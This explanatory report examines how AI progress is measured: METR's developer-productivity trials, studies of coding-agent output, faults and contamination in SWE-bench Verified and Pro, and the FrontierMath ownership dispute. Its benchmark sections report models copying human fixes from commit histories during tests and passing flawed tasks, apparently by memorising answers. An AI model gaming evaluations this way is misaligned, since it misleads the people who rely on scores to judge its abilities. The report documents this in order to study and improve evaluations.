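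Marcus's case is stronger still if the measured gains are narrow. In a later thread, Karpathy explained that AI has progressed dramatically in areas like programming because software can check the answers, which gives training a clear reward, while writing is much harder to score. He added that businesses pay more for skills like programming, so companies concentrate on them. METR's tasks are also well specified, and software can grade them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. Ordinary ChatGPT users could therefore have been right that their conversations had improved little while the time horizon kept growing.

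Marcus's argument about pretraining held up for this period. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. He was also partly right about structured reasoning, since models improved greatly once they learned to work in steps, but OpenAI achieved this by training the same kind of network further, without the separate symbolic methods that Marcus favours.

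The evidence did not support the broader claim that progress had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. According to Goedecke, Marcus had also taken GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek as proof of a wall, but better models followed each one. In May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's launch, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

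## Whether programmers can tell how much AI helps them

Programmers often judge a coding model by how much faster they think it makes them. Researchers can check this impression by timing the work. METR, the nonprofit that estimates how long a task each model can complete, did this in 2025 and also asked the programmers how they thought AI affected their speed.

### METR's randomised trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then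 decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The coin toss made it unlikely that developers would use AI mainly on the easy tasks. Developers also had to define each task before the toss, so splitting one task into several or padding the code could not make AI look more helpful. Studies that count finished changes or lines of code are open to these problems. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions. These tasks took 34% longer on average than the others, and 19% longer after the researchers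 adjusted for difficulty.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measurement | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The trial is stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but the developers' own estimate lies 22 points outside it.

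### Why the developers were wrong

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which they couldn't observe because they did each task only once. If a task would take 100 minutes by hand but takes 119 with AI, a developer who believes AI saved 20% of the time must think it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand, and nothing in a normal working day would correct that belief.

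In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have assumed that easier work was also faster, although Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

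The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and considered five likely. One was that developers overestimated how much AI would help, so they kept using it when they could have worked by hand. They also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Finally, the models were unreliable: developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. The sample was too small to test these causes separately, so the list is partly informed guesswork.

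Some simpler explanations for the slowdown fit the data poorly. Developers who worked in a similar editor in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, and the recordings showed only three cases of someone using AI when it wasn't allowed. Prior experience with Cursor made little difference.

The result may not apply to other kinds of work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task and found that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval. Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. They add that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

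### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe the results as an unreliable signal. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

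The returning developers' result moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large change if the two estimates were independent. But only ten of the original 16 returned, METR cut the pay to $50 an hour, and the developers chose their tasks differently.

This last change matters most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. If a developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours either way, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of almost half. If the developer submits only the other nine, the experiment would show no saving.

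Other developers refused to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for an agent, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate was about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, but it couldn't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

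The refusals are mainly evidence of what developers believe and enjoy. The first trial showed that developers can like a tool and believe it saves them time even when it slows them down.

METR considered several new designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments in which everyone does the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of the same-task design. Everyone used AI, which removed the reason to refuse, but participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it. The task also had a single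 number to improve, which suits coding agents particularly well.

### The winter of 2025–26

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. It scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the news brief *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic's previous coding model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 77.2%. OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on this benchmark because of flawed tests and contamination. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The 3.7-point gain did not suggest that programmers would soon describe a turning point.

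Simon Willison, who created the pelican test, did not announce one on the day either. His post was titled *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025). Three weeks later he asked GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to translate a library for reading web pages from Python into JavaScript. While he bought and decorated a Christmas tree, it wrote 9,000 lines of code that passed about 9,200 existing tests.

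On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that the new models felt like "an inflection point", because small improvements had carried them across an invisible line. Four days later he said he now wrote less than a tenth of his code by hand. In February, the writer and former software executive Paul Ford wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had "suddenly got much better" in November. Andrej Karpathy wrote on 26 February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The next day, Willison linked to a post by Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, who called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released months earlier.

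Willison collected these statements because they agreed with him, so they don't show how common the experience was. They also differ on which month the change came. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison recalls that he and many others experimented with the agents over the December holidays and began using them for real work in January. Some of the apparent jump may therefore reflect when people had time to try the agents.

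Still, the claim differs from the one METR's developers got wrong. They estimated time saved compared with work they hadn't done. Willison mainly observed that Opus 4.5 usually got things right, whereas he had needed to correct earlier models too often for them to be clearly faster. A programmer can observe corrections directly, and the JavaScript library was judged mostly by tests. Woolf's "order of magnitude" is a much less reliable kind of estimate.

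A small improvement can also change whether a tool is worth using. Suppose a job takes h minutes by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends c minutes on prompts and checking, and the result is usable with probability p. If it isn't, the programmer does the job by hand after all. The average time with the agent is then

c + (1 − p)h

so the agent saves time only if p is greater than c/h. Take a one-hour job with 30 minutes of prompting and checking, in which the agent must get 20 steps right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time and takes about 69 minutes on average. At 97% per step, it succeeds 54% of the time and takes about 57 minutes. Two more points per step turn a loss into a gain. The example is invented and ignores partial repairs, but it shows how a modest rise in a benchmark score could accompany a large change in how people work.

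Willison's own test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, did not show the change. In Opus 4.5's drawing, included in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the pelican looked like a duck and the bicycle was badly misshapen.

Later data partly support the reports. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in early 2025, comparing their number of commits (saved sets of changes to a project) with that of similar developers a year earlier. The increase in commits shrank and then levelled off during the summer and autumn, but it grew sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. These developers already knew the tool, and earlier users of an AI system whose model had not changed showed no similar late rise. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute most of the growth to better models. Experiments over the holidays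 could explain some of the growth, since commits to toy projects count the same as any others.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect inside one company and didn't find it. After the release of Opus 4.5, developers who used AI gained no more than colleagues who didn't. But by then few developers worked without AI, so the estimate is imprecise. The method also can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once. There is good evidence that coding agents became more useful that winter, but it doesn't establish by how much.

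### Twice the changes, 30% more releases

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed sets of changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The records covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

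Developers who know that their employer counts pull requests can split their work into smaller ones. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI's share of the doubling is harder to determine. He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues in the same months, and estimated an increase of about 1.5 times at April 2026 usage levels. The rest of the rise reached all developers together, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. Other methods gave smaller effects. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects begun before 2022, it was about 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding of no benefit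 in old, familiar projects.

The number of reversals of earlier changes per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but the number of pull requests grew faster, so the share of pull requests that were reversals did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because a reversal happens only if someone notices a problem, and people were checking less. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

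Demirer and colleagues measured more stages of software production, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They combined the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
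| Commits | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (+30%) |

Both studies measured pull requests and found roughly similar increases, 2.5 times in one and 2.09 times in the other. The study by He and colleagues did not count releases, the versions that developers publish for users, so a doubling of pull requests doesn't contradict a 30% rise in releases.

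Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work between stages. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release, and more code doesn't replace that work. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which the paper estimates at 0.25, a low value. In a simplified version of its model with one stage and equal weights, output depends on the amount of code X and human effort H as

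Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise Y by no more than 26%. The reviewers at He and colleagues' company were such a bottleneck, and their case shows that a company can ease it by letting software do the reviewing.

Programmers overestimate their gains, perhaps partly because they watch the code appear, where AI has its largest effect, while the delays arise in review and other later work. METR's trial counted time spent on changes after review, but developers may have given that time less weight in their estimates.

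The figures in the table need some care because they average each developer's own percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 300. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps at the start of a busy period, which could bias the results. Adopting Docker, a programming tool without AI, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%, which gives an idea of how large that bias could be. Counting releases has a different weakness, because a release may contain more than it used to.

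For that reason, Demirer and colleagues also looked at what reached users. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for free software. Total use of new apps during the apps' first three months did not increase on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data can't show which.

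## SWE-bench Verified and why OpenAI stopped reporting it

SWE-bench Verified measures only whether code passes tests, a stage that comes long before the code reaches users. For about 18 months, developers routinely reported their scores on it when they launched new coding models. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark in August 2024, stopped reporting its scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

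The tasks come from SWE-bench, a larger benchmark published in 2023. It uses GitHub issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Programmers had already resolved each issue with a pull request that contained the code change and tests for it. Each task starts with the project as it was before that change. The model receives this code and the text of the issue, then edits the files without seeing the tests.

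The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so these tests check whether the model has fixed the issue. The second group passed both before and after, so these check that the model hasn't broken anything else. A solution counts only if it passes every test. In one straightforward task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that it no longer does.

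Some tasks are less fair, because programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix rather than every fix that would work. In another task, a user of the library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The project's developers chose to retire the setting and show a warning. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, which the developers had settled in a discussion that the model can't read.

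OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company tried to remove such tasks. It hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers grading each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vagueness and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

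Most of the remaining tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that annotators expected 91% of them to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The human-written fixes for the quickest tasks changed five lines on average. Nearly half of all tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score therefore shows that a model can make small, clearly described fixes in a few well-known projects, which is useful but much narrower than software engineering as a whole.

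### What the audit found

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, a gain of 30 tasks. The remaining tasks might have been too hard for the models, or they might have been faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

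| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A test is too narrow if it rejects correct solutions for differing from the original fix in some detail. One issue concerned Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, whose diagrams left out declared variable types. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. A model that fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name therefore fails before the tests check its work.

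A test is too wide if it checks for things the issue didn't request. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. In one task, the issue is that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. But the original pull request fixed this and two other issues, including one about the kinds of p that the function accepts, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

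Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much lower error rate. Brand and Denain looked at the five best submissions on the public leaderboard in 2025 and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that proportion to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

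Part of the disagreement must come from different standards, since OpenAI's reviewers rejected a larger share of a group that should have contained more solvable tasks. Epoch also looked for faulty tasks only among those that models failed, so its method counts a faulty task as sound if models pass it because they have memorised the answer. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still mentions the estimate of 5–10% but now labels the test "Flawed".

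OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark, because Anthropic held the record score of 80.9%. But the audit also exposed faults in OpenAI's own 2024 screening, and anyone can check the published examples against the code on GitHub.

### A ceiling near 84%

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so legitimate scores should level off around there. The record of 80.9% was already close, which would explain why progress had slowed.

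This ceiling is approximate. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can pass some of them without inside knowledge. It might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or fix nearby bugs in `nthroot_mod` that nobody had mentioned. OpenAI also didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and o3 may have remembered some of those answers.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Solving those tasks adds 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. If all 31 were among the 82, GPT-5.2 passed more than a third of the tasks it should have failed.

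Later models scored well above the ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives several scores, including those of Mythos 5, a version of the same model that has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from an earlier Anthropic report. By OpenAI's count, at most 418 tasks are sound, so each score implies that the model passed at least a certain number of flawed tasks.

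| Model | Score | Tasks passed, on average | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 of 82 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 470 | 52 of 82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 of 82 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 478 | 60 of 82 |

Thorough work could explain some of this, because a model that fixes everything suspicious near the reported fault can pass tests that check more than the issue describes. But only 26 of the flawed tasks have such tests. Mythos 5 must also have passed at least 34 of the other 56, most of which require matching a detail that the issue doesn't give.

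The model may have remembered the details, or it may have become better at predicting what a project's developers would do. Pylint's code already contained a function called `get_visibility`, so a model could plausibly guess the name `get_annotation`. The engineers may also have misjudged some tasks as impossible. In a later audit of another benchmark, OpenAI acknowledged that models can often resolve an ambiguity by studying the surrounding code. A score of 95% therefore doesn't prove cheating, but it can't simply mean that the model solves 95% of issues as described.

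The uncertain ceiling also makes it hard to measure progress. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted scores into the length of task a model completes half the time. Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% gave an estimate of 6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% gave 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method, because without a known saturation point the results "could really be anything".

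### Three ways to detect contamination

OpenAI most directly tested whether models could recite the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the reference fix and had 15 turns to try different prompts to elicit it. One AI judge rated how much each reply revealed about the task, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. Staff then reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

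Each of the three models reproduced the repair or specific details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini described the fault and gave the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Opus quoted a code comment word for word.

Recitation proves that a model has seen the material, since nobody could work out such details from an identifier, but not that the memory raised its score, because the model might have solved the task anyway. A failure to recite proves little, as another prompt might have worked. OpenAI published examples rather than a count for each model, so readers can't tell whether a model has memorized five tasks or 300. The company says it found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but gives no figure.

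A second method is to look for knowledge that the prompt didn't contain. In one Django task, the tests need a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting "around 4.1 or 4.2". Unlike recitation, this is evidence of memory during an actual attempt at the task. But the setting also appears in Django's release notes, which human programmers read too, so the example shows knowledge of the later software without showing that the model had seen the benchmark. The method also fails if a model uses what it remembers without writing it down.

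Anthropic applied a similar method to finished code in its report on Mythos Preview. An AI auditor estimated the probability that each solution came from memory. It looked for signs such as copied code where other approaches would have worked, or a comment with the same distinctive wording as the original. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If the auditor flagged any attempt by any of the compared models, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

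At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any version, which would leave at least 9.6 of its 13.1 points on Verified. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. The small drop is good evidence that most of the lead is real, although the auditor would probably miss a remembered solution that the model had reworded.

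It is weaker evidence about the ceiling. Removing 8–15% of Verified means removing 40 to 75 tasks, which could include most or all of the 52 flawed tasks that Mythos Preview must have passed. Anthropic noted that the model's results were consistent with its having memorised some of the harder tasks. Mythos Preview could therefore be much better than Opus 4.6 and still have gained its last ten points through memorisation. The pass rate on OpenAI's 82 tasks, with and without those the auditor flagged, would help settle the question.

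The third method compares scores on old questions with scores on new ones of the same kind. Researchers used it in 2024 to check GSM8K for contamination, with a set of new questions called GSM1k. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Anthropic searched its training data and found the text of most of the questions and answers. It then rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. So a benchmark can be in a model's training data without raising the model's score much.

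The comparison is reliable only if the new questions are as difficult as the originals. If the rewritten chart questions were slightly easier, they could have hidden a small benefit from memory. Harder questions would make a model look contaminated even when it wasn't. Anthropic left another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of its report because it couldn't write enough equivalent questions. SWE-bench would be even harder to rewrite because each new task needs a real project, a bug and a set of fair tests.

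### Solutions that pass but that nobody would merge

The tests can also be too lenient. A solution may pass them all and still be rejected by the project's maintainers, who decide what code goes into it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR had four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects review 296 solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The solutions covered 95 tasks, and nearly all had passed the automatic tests.

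The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs without being told which code came from a person. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR used this figure as its baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' passing solutions. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower than their automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

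Some rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the issue. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. That change greatly raises a benchmark score, even though maintainers still have to reject the code.

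To check whether the low baseline just reflected fussy maintainers, METR also counted a solution as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human repairs met roughly that standard, but the models' scores were still about half their scores on the automatic tests.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because human programmers normally get comments on their code and revise it. METR expects that better prompts or a round of feedback would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The result is strong evidence that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model resolves 60% of issues without help, but it doesn't show how much useful work a programmer could get from the same model.

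METR also examined whether the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance by maintainers was growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

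OpenAI's audit may be compatible with a METR finding that seems to contradict it. The maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where code they would have merged had failed the tests. A sample that small is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, and OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The two groups of reviewers also applied different standards, since a solution can work correctly, fail a test that is too narrow, and still be too untidy to merge.

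### The replacement had the same faults

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI's contamination test had also found some leaked material in SWE-bench Pro, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

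The recommendation lasted less than five months. In May 2026 the company Datacurve published its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit of SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the audit found that Pro's graders had given the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, so the finding needed independent confirmation.

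The testing firm Artificial Analysis had found a different fault in Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. These histories record every change, so a model can look up the human fix if the tester leaves the later entries in place. This differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test, and it is easier to prevent. Epoch AI, for example, deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

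OpenAI then audited Pro and described the process in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July.

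Nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure, because "broken" also covers tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI's engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves about 25% in which a correct solution could fail.

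By the same reasoning, a model without inside knowledge of the benchmark should top out at about 75% on Pro by OpenAI's count, or between 76% and 85% by the independent count. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which is above OpenAI's implied ceiling but within the independent range. This is much weaker evidence of inside knowledge than the same model's 95.5% on Verified.

Faulty tasks also can't explain why scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, because the tasks were just as faulty at the start. Copying and contamination could account for part of the rise. But when Anthropic removed the Pro tasks that its auditor had flagged, Mythos Preview kept at least 20.9 points of its 24.4-point lead over Opus 4.6. Much of the improvement was probably real, even if neither the first score nor the last accurately measures the share of issues a model can solve.

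Rankings are less reliable. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, more than ten points behind Claude Opus 4.8. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and led its nearest competitor by 16 points. The two comparisons may not have included the same Claude models, and their tasks, languages and graders differ. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models instead of adapting old pull requests. Such tasks would avoid tests designed around one person's fix, but their makers would still have to check them and keep the answers out of training data.

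## FrontierMath: errors, ownership and near-perfect scores

Epoch AI had already built such a benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It asked experts to write new problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished. Even so, there was a dispute over who could see the answers, and 42% of the problems had errors.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (November 2024). More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to it. Leading models already scored over 90% on older tests such as GSM8K, but none of the six that Epoch tried solved more than 2% of the new problems, even though they could write and run code. Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, looked at some of the hardest problems. Tao called them extremely challenging, and Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he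 saw.

The problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to what an advanced graduate student might explore. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Every answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check. The answer to one sample problem is a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Problem writers had to choose answers that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing. Under the current rules, a model can use up to a million tokens on a problem and must submit a short Python program that returns the answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

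Grading only the final answer is easy and objective, but it ignores the reasoning. A model could calculate a few small cases, notice a pattern and reach the right answer without being able to prove it. Reviewers checked the problems for such shortcuts, so they should be uncommon. The score still measures only how often a model finds the right answer, and a mathematician would need more than that to publish a result.

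### OpenAI's access and the o3 score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The following month, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

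The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and at first it mentioned the partnership without explaining who owned the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved, although the contract would have let Epoch tell them that an AI company was paying. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting agency Digital Applied, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

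Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured a score much lower than 25%. People feared that OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, but the difference could have a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI might have changed the model between December and April, or given it more computing time or better tools than Epoch did. The two tests might also have used different problems, since FrontierMath was still growing.

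The evidence best supports computing time and tools as the explanation for the gap in scores. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's staff noted that OpenAI's announcements for o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two very different scores, one at most 10% and the other at least 25%. Epoch's own test of o3-mini at high effort gave 11%, close to the lower score. The commenter didn't know how OpenAI had reached the higher scores, but had seen the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, which was extremely long and included the model catching its own mistakes.

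More resources can therefore produce a gap this large even with the same model and problems, though a change in either could have contributed to the gap for o3. Extra resources also explain o3's gap better than memorised answers do, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need a long calculation to give it. The 25% was probably a real result, but the commenter was fairly sure that no customer could get that performance from the model.

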